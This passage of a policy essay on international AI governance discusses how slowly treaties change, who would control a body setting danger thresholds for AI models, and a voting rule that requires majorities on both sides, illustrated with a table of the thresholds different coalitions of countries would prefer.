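*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) argues for independent certification of companies and points out that developers already produce much of the raw evidence for it, including evaluations, monitoring logs and incident records. It concedes that a certificate changes behaviour only when laws or customers give it force.

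### Speed, leading states and national experiments

Treaties change more slowly than AI models. Members of the air-pollution convention agreed on tighter limits in 2012, but the limits didn't take effect until 2019. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicts that binding treaties will be impossible for many AI issues in the near future and that a patchwork of institutions will emerge instead. It also warns that a dissatisfied country could then turn to whichever institution suits it. The Montreal voting rule offers a partial solution to the slowness of treaties. A treaty could set who decides and by what majority, and leave the thresholds to a body that can change them in weeks.

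Whoever controls that body would have a lot of power. The IAEA's board reserves seats for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology, and Trager and colleagues suggest something similar for AI, balanced by giving other countries a say. The leading states might not join without reserved seats, but they could use them to keep thresholds lenient. Their companies could also lobby for lenient thresholds, as Maggi and Ossa's work on product standards would predict. Requiring consensus doesn't solve this, because in practice it tends to favour powerful states too.

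A single standard could also end useful experiments. California requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, Europe can restrict sales, and nobody yet knows which works better. If every country adopted the same bad rule, they would have no other rule to compare it with. A common minimum would avoid most of this loss, because countries could still try stricter rules. Countries may lose little by sharing decision thresholds in particular, because disasters are so rare that a lenient country could go years without learning anything from its experiment.

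### Agreement among the wrong countries

Even a fully enforced threshold shared by many countries can be too lenient for the world if the countries that agreed on it get a larger share of the benefit than of the harm. Suppose a second developer state joins the home state from the earlier example, followed by a group of rich importers. As before, the world loses 99 from a false negative and 1 from a false positive.

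| Who agrees on the threshold | Share of benefit | Share of harm | Threshold that suits them best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home state alone | 60% | 5% | 10.8% |
| Two developer states | 80% | 20% | 3.9% |
| Developer states and rich importers | 95% | 40% | 2.3% |
| All countries | 100% | 100% | 1% |
| Poorer countries alone | 5% | 60% | 0.08% |

Each new group brings the threshold closer to the global optimum, and the agreement between the two developer states achieves most of the improvement. But the developer states and rich importers would still clear a model with a 2% chance of being dangerous, even though the expected loss to the world is 1.98 from clearing it and 0.98 from designating it. They could do so while acting in good faith and complying perfectly.

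Giving every country one vote would cause the opposite error. Most countries would be in the last row, and if they voted selfishly, they would withhold models that were very probably harmless and useful. The Montreal rule avoids both extremes by requiring a majority on each side. In the example, the two developer states would prefer a threshold of 3.9%, and all other countries together would prefer about 0.25%. A threshold of 1% lies within that range. For any threshold outside the range, there is one inside it that both groups would prefer.

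Affected countries may not get that kind of vote. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that an interviewer asked Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, how poorer countries could have more than "a performative seat at the table". She answered that agreement among 193 states was almost impossible. A treaty could start with fewer members and still reserve half the votes on its thresholds for countries without a frontier developer.

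The outcome would also depend on what happens when the two sides can't agree. If no common threshold applies until both have approved one, the developer states can keep their own thresholds by refusing every proposal. A strict provisional threshold that applies until both sides agree would give them a reason to negotiate.
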